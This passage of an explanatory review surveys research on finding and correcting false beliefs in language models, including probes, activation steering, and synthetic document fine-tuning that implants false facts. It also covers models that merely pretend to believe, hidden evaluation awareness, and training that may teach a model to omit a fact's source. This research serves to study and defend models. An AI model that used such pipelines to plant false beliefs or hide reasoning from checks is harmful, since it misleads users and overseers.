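They used two kinds of question that models often get wrong. One asks for a person with a given profession and birthplace, such as a politician born in New York City. The other names a celebrity's little-known parent and asks who their child is. They collected each model's wrong answers, such as Hillary Clinton for the New York question, and asked the model separately where that person was born. They kept only the cases where its reply contradicted its first answer, so the model had the knowledge to notice the mistake. They then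 put the wrong answer back at the start of the model's response and let it continue.

The smaller models usually did not retract their wrong answers. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, retracted 26 percent of its wrong answers about birthplaces and 15 percent of those about celebrities' parents. Qwen2.5 and Olmo 2, about the same size, retracted 11 and 13 percent of their wrong answers about birthplaces and at most 3 percent of those about parents. A Llama model with 70 billion weights retracted 53 percent of its wrong answers about birthplaces. The low retraction rates resemble the blind spot that Tsui measured, but Yang and Jia also looked for the cause inside the model.

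They trained a probe on the activations just after each of 2,400 short answers to unrelated questions. Half the answers were right and half were wrong. They then applied the probe to the models' own answers. Its score was a fairly poor predictor of whether an answer was correct but a much better predictor of whether the model would retract it. Three measures of the model's uncertainty hardly helped, with AUROC scores between 50 and 53.

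Yang and Jia conclude that a model can treat an answer as correct while writing it, even if it states facts that contradict the answer when asked directly. They call this momentary assessment an internal belief. Kassner and colleagues use "belief" more strictly, requiring consistent answers across questions. A model might say that swallows are birds when asked, yet treat "fish" as correct halfway through a plan for a nest box. Such a model would need practice recalling the fact, as it would for any other stored fact it fails to retrieve.

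### Changing the assessment

To test whether the models use what the probe detects, Yang and Jia calculated a direction from the same set of short answers:

v = average activation after right answers − average activation after wrong answers

They then changed the activation h at the last token of the model's answer:

h′ = h ± αv

Adding v makes the rest of the network process the answer as if it were right, and subtracting v makes it process the answer as if it were wrong. The number α sets the strength of either change. The table shows the results on the birthplace questions, where about half of the answers were right. The last column gives the share of retractions after subtracting v that were justified.

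| Model | Wrong answers retracted, no change | Adding v | Subtracting v | Justified retractions, subtracting v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 0.7% | 92.7% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 1.3% | 83.6% | 50.5% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 13.2% | 0.2% | 76.2% | 52.1% |

The direction clearly controls retraction, although it might represent something close to belief, such as how plausible an answer looks, rather than belief itself. Subtracting v isn't enough to correct errors, because it also made the models take back most of their right answers. To make retraction more selective, Yang and Jia trained a second probe on the model's own right and wrong answers and subtracted v only when that probe judged an answer wrong. Llama then retracted 74 percent of its wrong answers, and 81 percent of its retractions were justified.

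Part of the effect comes from making the model write more. Unmodified, Llama ended its sentence right after the answer 74 percent of the time on these questions. With v subtracted, it almost never did, and it often went on to mention the person's birthplace, which exposed the contradiction. Adding the word "is" after the answer, without subtracting v, raised retractions of wrong answers from 26 to 57 percent on the birthplace questions but made no difference on the questions about parents. When "is" was present, subtracting v still increased retraction on both sets of questions, so subtracting v does more than keep the sentence going.

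The effect extends to arithmetic reasoning. Yang and Jia took 188 GSM8K problems that Llama had solved wrongly and had GPT-4.1 mark the first wrong token. Subtracting v at that token and the nine before it corrected the answer in 37.8 percent of cases. Adding v, which should have made the model more confident in its mistake, also corrected 17.6 percent. Some of the improvement therefore comes simply from disturbing the model, and the difference of about 20 percentage points is a better measure of what the direction contributes. The method also depends on finding the mistake first.

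### What fine-tuning changes inside the model

Yang and Jia used the same probe to examine retraining. They fine-tuned the models on answers followed by "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer". Llama then rejected 85 percent of its wrong answers to new birthplace questions, up from 26 percent. However, the share of rejected answers that were in fact wrong fell from 90 to 78 percent.

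A model could learn to write these phrases without changing how it assesses an answer internally. To check this, Yang and Jia applied the original probe to the fine-tuned models without retraining it. The probe's scores matched the correctness of the answers more closely than before fine-tuning, and adding or subtracting the original v still controlled what the models wrote. Fine-tuning seems to have made the internal assessment more accurate, at least for questions similar to the training examples.

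An engineer who retrains a model on "swallows are birds" could make the same comparison. If the model writes "birds" but its activations still resemble those that follow a false statement, it may have learned only the wording. If they resemble those that follow a true statement, that is some evidence that the model's belief has changed, but not proof, because fine-tuning can change activations enough to make a probe trained beforehand unreliable.

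### Comparing a model before and after retraining

Retraining can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that have nothing to do with the correction. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, developed the Activation Difference Lens to show what fine-tuning has changed, without using the training data. They run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and compare their activations in the middle layer. For each of the first five token positions, they calculate

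δ = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

A narrow correction should change little on unrelated text, and any changes should have no common subject. If δ points to a subject, the fine-tuning has pushed the model towards that subject everywhere.

The lens translates δ into words in several ways. One method inserts δ into a prompt where the model has been repeating tokens and checks which tokens the model produces next. Another adds a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers everyday requests. When the researchers did this with a model trained on false facts about baking and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about a cake-baking method instead.

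Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They had implanted false facts in 20 of them by synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on machine-written documents that all presuppose a chosen fact. Most of the others had learned to give harmful advice or to play a word-guessing game. GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had learned from fine-tuning. With the lens and five test prompts, it identified at least the general subject or behaviour for 91 percent of the models, compared with 39 percent when it had 50 prompts but no lens. It was less successful with details. Even with the lens, it reached one of the top two grades on a five-point scale for only 30 percent of the models.

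The likely reason for these traces is that all the training documents share a subject. A model can predict them slightly better by leaning towards baking at every token, and nothing in the training data penalises it for doing so elsewhere. To test this, the researchers removed the change along δ and kept the rest:

new activation = Ph(original) + (I − P)h(fine-tuned)

P is the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector lying along δ, and I is the identity matrix. For example, with δ = (1, 0), an original activation of (0.2, 0.5) and a fine-tuned activation of (3, 0.7), the result is (0.2, 0.7).

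They did this with three small models trained on false facts. All three became worse at predicting their training documents, so leaning towards the subject had helped there. On unrelated text, two of the three became better, so the fine-tuning had been harming their predictions on other subjects. The third became slightly worse, but replacing activations along arbitrary directions affected it about as much.

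### Detecting a correction that spread too widely

Results from Minder and colleagues suggest that the lens could help check a correction, although they did not study corrections. Suppose an engineer fine-tunes a model on thousands of traces that all explain that swallows are birds. The engineer could run the old and new models on recipes, contracts and news reports, then use the lens to translate the difference in their activations into words. If "bird", "wings" and "nest" appear, the correction is affecting the model's activations on unrelated text. The engineer wouldn't need to guess which questions might reveal this effect, but would still need ordinary tests to find out whether it changes any answers.

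A likely remedy is to mix other text into the training data. Adding 4,000 samples of web text to 40,000 documents about a false fact greatly reduced the traces. When the amounts were equal, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject. But the models also accepted the implanted facts less firmly, especially the smallest Llama model. Mixing in unrelated text could therefore weaken a correction as well as contain it.

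The lens would probably miss errors closer to the subject. If the retrained model began to call bats birds, its activations on recipes or contracts might not show the error. The engineer would have to ask the model directly about bats and other flying animals.

### What the methods require

All of these methods need access to activations, so someone who can only sample a model's text or retrain it through a developer's service cannot use them. The lens also needs a copy of the model from before the retraining.

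The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. Based on the dimensions Zhao and colleagues give, each transcoder has about 1.1 billion weights, so a set for all 32 layers of Llama has about 34 billion, more than four times as many as the model itself. The researchers trained the transcoders on 10 billion tokens of text, and CRV then has to build a graph for every step it checks. They describe CRV as a research tool, not a practical checker. Yang and Jia used a single graphics processor for their experiments on the smaller models.

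The evidence also comes mostly from small models. Zhao and colleagues tested only one model, with 8 billion weights, and neither they nor Yang and Jia studied models trained to reason at length. Yang and Jia excluded such models because these models already retract answers often and explore unnecessary alternatives. An internal signal that predicts retraction in a short answer may work differently in a reasoning trace where the model expresses doubt every few sentences.

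CRV and the probes also need training steps labelled as correct or incorrect. For GSM8K, Zhao and colleagues used a larger Llama model to label the steps. When people checked about 700 of the Boolean and arithmetic steps, they agreed with that model 84 percent of the time and with one another 87 percent of the time. Most disagreements were about steps that followed an earlier mistake, so the researchers discarded everything after the first wrong step. Labels for factual premises would have the same weakness as the judge in LogicTrack, because if the labelling model shares a false belief, the classifier will learn to accept it.

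## Testing whether a correction has replaced the old belief

A model that has learned to answer "bird" when asked what a swallow is may still rely on its old belief and plan an underwater nest box. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) use the term "belief depth" for how closely a fact inserted by researchers behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They measure whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, whether the fact withstands scrutiny, and whether the model's activations represent it as true. They applied these measures to the same facts inserted by prompting, weight editing, and synthetic document fine-tuning.

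### How synthetic document fine-tuning works

A model originally learns that swallows are birds from many texts that take it for granted, such as field guides, news reports and stories. Synthetic document fine-tuning imitates this. Wang and colleagues at Anthropic described the method in April 2025, and Slocum and colleagues use a version with five steps:

1. Write a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the fact is true, including its background and consequences.
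2. Have a language model list types of document, then ideas for each type, and then write a full document for each idea.
3. Have the language model criticise and revise each document.
4. Put the same short tag at the start of every document, and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. Fine-tune the model to predict all this text except the tag.

The main experiments used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens, per fact. Generating them cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku and $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a similar pipeline. It starts with 11 key facts and generates 75 document types for each fact and 40 ideas for each type, or 33,000 ideas in total. Each idea produces between one and ten documents.

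The universe context determines which other beliefs should change, a question Hase and colleagues raised about editing. If gravity followed a different law, for example, the length of the year might change, or something might keep it the same. The context specifies which, so the documents don't contradict one another. An engineer correcting the swallow belief could take the context from a reference book.

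Slocum and colleagues also tested which features of the documents matter. Consistency with the context and clear statements of the fact helped a good deal, while realism mattered much less. The credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made no difference. Varying the documents had little effect on answers to direct questions but a large effect on answers to indirect ones. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of "swallows are birds" might therefore answer correctly when asked whether swallows are birds, but still make mistakes when asked to plan a nest box for them.

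### Twenty-four false facts

The researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a Llama model with 70 billion weights. They grouped the facts by plausibility.

| Class | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious (contradicts basic knowledge) | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square |
| Subtle (a plausible technical falsehood) | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
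| Event before the model's training data ends | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV Golf league in 2022 |
| Event after the training data ends | 5 | The Assad government crushed the Syrian uprising of December 2024 |

The prompting method used the best of 20 persuasive system prompts that Claude wrote for each fact. The weight edits used AlphaEdit, which needs short statements with a subject and an object. Each universe context was therefore split into single claims, and every claim was edited into the model.

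### Using a fact without being asked about it

Three tests measured whether a model applied an implanted fact when the prompt didn't mention it. One of the false facts was that cakes are baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. In the first test, the model did a practical task, such as writing code for a smart oven. In the second, it answered a question about a consequence of the fact, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs. In the third, it made a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from several assumptions, of a quantity such as a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Hotter ovens wear out differently, so the belief should affect the estimate.

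Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one. The researchers left out ambiguous responses, so the score was

belief rate = responses fitting the false fact / responses fitting either fact

A model that usually avoids the subject can therefore get a high score from a few responses. This matters most for events after the training data ends. When asked directly about such events, the unmodified model declined to answer about half the time, and the fine-tuned model about a fifth of the time.

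Prompting and document fine-tuning both did well on all three tests, though less well on practical tasks involving egregious facts. AlphaEdit largely failed, and Slocum and colleagues conclude that it did not make the facts part of how the model reasons about related subjects.

One Fermi estimate shows what the judge had to look for. The implanted belief was that traders are unconsciously drawn to prices in certain mathematical proportions, the Fibonacci ratios. The models had to estimate how much tuition revenue universities in the northeastern United States earn from graduate programmes that combine psychology with finance. The model trained on documents cited the invented research as a reason for the programmes' growth and estimated $66 million. The edited model did not mention the research and estimated $23.4 million. The prompted model mentioned it but estimated $23 million, almost the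 same as the edited model, so a model can cite a belief without the belief having much effect on the result.

AlphaEdit failed partly because the facts being edited depended on context. For example, the statement "the amendment passed by 52 to 48 percent" means little unless the model knows which amendment it refers to. Adding that context to the sentence creates another problem, because the activation AlphaEdit uses to represent the subject also depends on the words before it. The edits often implanted one detail of a story without connecting it to the rest, and adding more rewordings of each claim did not consistently help.

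AlphaEdit might do better with "Swallows are birds" than with a story about concrete, because the sentence fits its format better. But there is reason not to expect much, since AlphaEdit did poorly on implied facts in Ren and colleagues' tests, even though those tests used simple facts. *Believe It or Not* tests only one editing method in detail, so its results may not apply to all weight edits.

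### Scrutiny, debate and longer reasoning

The next tests challenged the belief. In one, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the implanted fact. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact for four turns of conversation.

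Models often abandoned beliefs implanted by a prompt but mostly kept those implanted by documents, except for some egregiously false ones. For example, the researchers implanted the claim that Kansas voters had passed an amendment in August 2022 to remove abortion rights from the state constitution. Voters had actually rejected it. When warned that they had learned something false, the prompted and edited models both gave the real result, but the model trained on documents still said the amendment had passed. In the debate, it defended this answer with details from the documents.

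Some beliefs passed one test and failed another. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A corrected model could likewise plan a suitable nest box for swallows and still accept a passage that says they have gills.

When a simulated web search returned the true account, models trained on documents often gave up the false one. But a search that returned the false account also changed the unmodified model's answers, by about as much for most classes of fact. Models seem to give a lot of weight to any search result that looks authoritative. If a corrected model agrees with a web page that calls swallows fish, that may not mean the correction failed, since a model that never had the false belief might agree too.

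Making a model reason for longer did not consistently weaken its implanted beliefs. The researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and tried four ways to lengthen its reasoning, such as asking for more steps or forcing it to use a set number of tokens. The model switched from one belief to the other in at most 10 percent of its traces. In one trace, it acknowledged that 350°F is the usual advice for cakes but still chose 450°F.

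These traces were no longer than about 1,200 tokens, because beyond that the model only repeated itself. Answers in Syed's tests of a repaired Qwen model took 22,000 tokens each, so the result may not hold for models that can benefit from longer reasoning. If it does hold, a model that begins a trace with "swallows are fish" will rarely correct itself later, which makes it more important that training changes the first premise.

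### What truth probes detect

A model could act as if a fact were true while its activations still mark the fact as false. To check this, Slocum and colleagues trained a standard truth probe on 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects, such as whether a named thing is a company or a plant. For an activation h at the end of a statement, the probe calculates

P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

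where training sets the vector w and the number b. The researchers then gave the model pairs of statements, one with the implanted answer and one with the original answer. They counted a success only if the probe rated the implanted answer true and the original answer false. After a successful correction, the same kind of probe should rate "a swallow is a bird" as true and "a swallow is a fish" as false.

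Both prompting and document fine-tuning passed this test for most facts, though not for the most egregious ones. But many of the prompted beliefs had failed under scrutiny, so passing the test does not show that a belief will last.

The adversarial probe is harder to pass because its training data includes implanted facts. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, and also included 20 subjects they had not edited. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of these 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. If any single direction in the activations distinguishes true facts from implanted falsehoods in general, this probe should be able to find it.

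With document fine-tuning, the adversarial probes classified most of the false facts as false, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The probes' training included implanted true facts to stop them from simply detecting which facts came from synthetic documents. When the researchers left these true facts out, the probes caught more of the false facts about earlier events.

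A probe can also distinguish two facts for reasons unrelated to whether the model believes them. The researchers broke down one adversarial probe into recognisable concepts, which included false statements, hypothetical scenarios, and a contrast between the normal and the surprising. The synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, which may have had a detectable effect on the model. Documents written to correct the swallow belief should therefore present it as ordinary that swallows are birds.

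Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for signs of disbelief with the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words. They counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the lens while a Qwen model with 8 billion weights gave answers that relied on a false fact. Many of these words appeared for the unmodified model. After the model was fine-tuned on documents about the fact, these words were no longer common for that fact but still were for other false facts, which suggests that the change was specific. However, the models that rejected a fact wrote no answers relying on it, so the researchers measured their activations on answers that another model had written.

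### What this means for core beliefs

Document fine-tuning failed to securely implant the facts that contradict core knowledge. This could mean that core beliefs are the hardest to change, in which case a false one would also resist correction. But it could also mean that these facts failed because they conflict with the model's other knowledge, as a false law of gravity conflicts with the rest of physics. A true correction would then have an advantage, because the model's other knowledge would support it.

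The outcome for the swallow probably depends on what else the model believes. If it knows that swallows have wings and feathers and lay eggs in mud nests, "swallows are birds" fits well. If it also believes that swallows have gills and scales and live underwater, the truth will seem as implausible to it as the false law of gravity did, and the training documents would have to correct those beliefs too. *Believe It or Not* cannot show which case is more common, because it tests only changes from true beliefs to false ones.

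An engineer can estimate beforehand how hard a correction will be. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the unmodified model gave each false answer in multiple-choice questions. That probability accounted for nearly 60 percent of the variation in most of their measures of success. The model's ratings of each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 were a weaker predictor. Correcting a model that classifies swallows as fish should be easier if it gives "bird" a probability of 0.3 than if it gives "bird" 0.001.

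More documents also help with implausible facts. Belief in the more plausible facts was usually established with 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while belief in the egregious ones kept rising beyond that. One egregious fact was that programmers commonly mark code with a comment telling reviewers to ignore everything below it. With the same amount of training, belief in it was 80 percent after 40,000 different documents but only 50 percent after repeated passes through 2,000.

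### From implanting falsehoods to correcting them

Replacing a falsehood with the truth may be easier than these experiments suggest if the model already stores the truth, as Hossain and colleagues found with the names of office-holders. It may also be harder, as it was in Hase and colleagues' 2021 experiments. The 20 true facts in the probe experiment do not show which is the case, because the researchers added them as a control, not to replace false beliefs.

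Reversal tests, which change a model's belief and then try to change it back, come closer to showing whether a correction has replaced the old belief. Gu and colleagues found that facts they had overwritten and then restored with AlphaEdit were less secure than after the first edit. In an AI safety course project, *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal*, Le-Cascarino studied document fine-tuning by inserting a false belief and then training the model to give it up. The project scored each phase on 34 questions, too few to establish how easily such beliefs can be reversed in general.

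In a larger experiment, researchers could train a model on documents claiming that swallows are fish, then try to remove the belief by different methods. They could compare each result with the original model, which would be the standard for a complete correction. But a recently implanted belief may be easier to remove than one the model acquired in its original training, so researchers would also need to test naturally occurring errors.

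The comparison also leaves out corrected reasoning traces. *Believe It or Not* comes closest with synthetic conversations, in which someone asks a question and the assistant's answer relies on the false fact. Training on both sides of these conversations worked as well as training on documents, but training on only the assistant's side worked less well. Conversations also worked very well with GPT-4.1, which the researchers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service. The training text therefore doesn't have to look like a textbook or a news report.

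Corrected traces might work better than documents because they give the model practice in using "swallows are birds" as a step towards a conclusion, or worse because traces sampled from a few kinds of question are less varied than 40,000 documents. To find out, researchers could take the same set of false beliefs and correct one copy of the model with AlphaEdit, another with corrected traces and a third with documents, then give all three the same tests. Slocum and colleagues compared edits with documents, and Niwa and colleagues compared corrected premises with other training text, but neither comparison shows whether corrected traces or weight edits are better at replacing a false belief.

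Slocum and colleagues added a notice to the top of every training document stating that its contents were false, and the models still learned all except the egregious facts. Corrected traces like those Hu and colleagues made with LogicTrack could similarly strengthen a false belief, because they include flawed steps before the correction. When Slocum and colleagues instead trained a model on conversations in which it was told to pretend a fact was true, it did not believe the fact afterwards. A correction presented as a game or a hypothetical case may therefore have no effect on what the model believes in ordinary use.

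### Side effects on other beliefs

Document fine-tuning made models bring up the implanted subject too often. For example, one model was trained on a false fact about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When asked how regulators evaluate drugs for rare diseases, it cited Relyvrio and its invented trial results. This fits the finding in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on one subject shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text.

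Adding web pages reduced the problem, and the tag at the start of each document reduced it further. With the tag, the model can learn to associate the subject with tagged documents rather than with all text. The models still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than before. A corrected model might bring up swallows when someone asks about bats, which would be a nuisance but not a false belief. Counting mentions does not show whether the model's beliefs about bats have changed.

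A correction may change related beliefs less the further they are from its subject. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on politically liberal or conservative conversations. Their views changed less on questions further from the training topics, but the change still affected their results on a test of gender bias. After correcting a belief about swallows, an engineer should therefore check beliefs about swifts and bats first, but also sample more distant subjects.

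Sutradhar and Roger report a less obvious kind of damage. They asked models whether various things were real or fictional and recorded the probability that the answer was "real". They then calculated

reality separation = average P(real) for 24 real things − average P(real) for 24 fictional things

A score of 1 means the model perfectly separates real things from fictional ones, and 0 means it cannot tell them apart. The fictional things included famous ones, such as Hogwarts, and ones the researchers had made up, such as the Ondari River. Models fine-tuned on documents about a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell real things from fictional ones. Their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so those tests would not have revealed the damage.

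Documents about false facts often treat invented people and institutions as real, which might be why models trained on them accept other inventions. If so, an engineer could reduce the risk by writing the swallow documents from real sources, without made-up ornithologists. This explanation is untested, so reality separation would still be worth measuring after a correction.

### Believing and pretending

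*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check, and that a method that changes some of these tendencies may leave others unchanged. It describes an attempt to repeat the earlier Anthropic experiments with a false claim about honey spoiling. After training on 10,000 documents, a Llama model scored between 48 and 78 percent on four measures of belief. The unmodified model scored 100 percent on all four when a prompt told it to pretend the claim was true. The prompted model presumably did not believe the claim, so a high score does not rule out role play.

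Slocum and colleagues ran a similar comparison with more demanding tests. The pretending model did well on direct questions but poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. In scenarios where acting on the false fact would cause real harm, the pretending model became much less likely to act on it. The model trained on documents mostly still did when the fact was subtle or concerned an event before the training data ended. This is good evidence that document fine-tuning does more than teach a model to pretend to believe a fact.

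However, the test with harmful situations is not decisive. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* also tried one, using the false claim that bleach is a good sports drink, and the results did not distinguish the methods as expected. A commenter suggested that the fine-tuned model had not learned the claim well. The post also describes DeepSeek's R1 giving harmful answers in a scenario that its own reasoning identified as fictional, so reluctance to do harm does not always stop a model from playing a role.

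Measures of belief become less reliable when developers train models to score well on them. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in the prompt before each document, so that the model would accept new facts given in the prompt. On simple questions, the model went from acting on a new fact without attributing it to the prompt 9 percent of the time to doing so 86 percent of the time. They then used reinforcement learning to discourage the model from mentioning the prompt, which raised the score further, but they acknowledge that this makes the score harder to trust because the model may have learned only to leave the source out. Even after this training, the model gave up facts under pressure more readily than models trained on documents about a single fact.

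The idea of belief-like tendencies fits the behaviour of the model that used a false law of gravity and also recognised it as false. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the tendencies of strong models agree with one another fairly well, at least for uncertain cases described in a prompt. An engineer can correct a model without settling whether it has real beliefs, but should test it in many situations and report each result separately, because an average could hide a situation where the old belief survives.

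### Tests for a corrected model

Before correcting the swallow belief, an engineer should save a copy of the model, record its answers, and set aside test questions that will not appear in the training data. The corrected model should then go through these tests:

1. Ask what kind of animal a swallow is, in several wordings and languages. Let the model write its own answer, then have it choose from a list that includes "fish".
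2. Give it tasks that depend on the answer without mentioning it, such as planning a nest box or writing software that assigns a zoo's animals to aviaries and aquariums.
3. Ask for an estimate that several steps connect to the belief, such as how much water a rescue centre needs to look after 20 injured swallows for a month. A model that still relies on the old belief will allow for tanks.
4. Ask it to find the errors in a passage that describes a swallow's gills, and in a correct passage, to make sure it doesn't object to everything.
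5. Have another model argue for four turns that swallows are fish, then supply a fake web page that agrees. Do the same with a claim that robins are fish, which the model never believed.
6. Sample reasoning traces from many long tasks and count how often "swallows are fish" appears, including cases where the model retracts it. Also ask for immediate answers.
7. With access to the activations, apply a truth probe trained on unrelated facts to "a swallow is a bird" and "a swallow is a fish".
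8. Check related facts that should not have changed, such as where swallows spend the winter, whether bats are mammals and whether flying fish are fish. Then check unrelated subjects, and whether the model can tell real species from invented ones.
9. Repeat the tests on two other copies of the original model. Tell one to pretend that swallows are birds, and fine-tune the other on similar text without the correction.

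If an uncorrected copy of the model that is only pretending to hold the new belief also passes a test, passing it is weak evidence that the corrected model's belief has changed. Comparing the corrected model with an uncorrected copy that isn't pretending shows whether the correction caused any improvement.

The tests a model fails help show what to do next. A model that passes the first test but fails the second and third needs training text that uses the fact in more varied situations. If arguments change its answers about swallows much sooner than its answers about robins, something in the model probably still supports the old belief, and the engineer should look for related false beliefs, such as that swallows have scales. If it starts calling flying fish birds, the correction has spread too far, and the training data needs examples of animals that only resemble birds.
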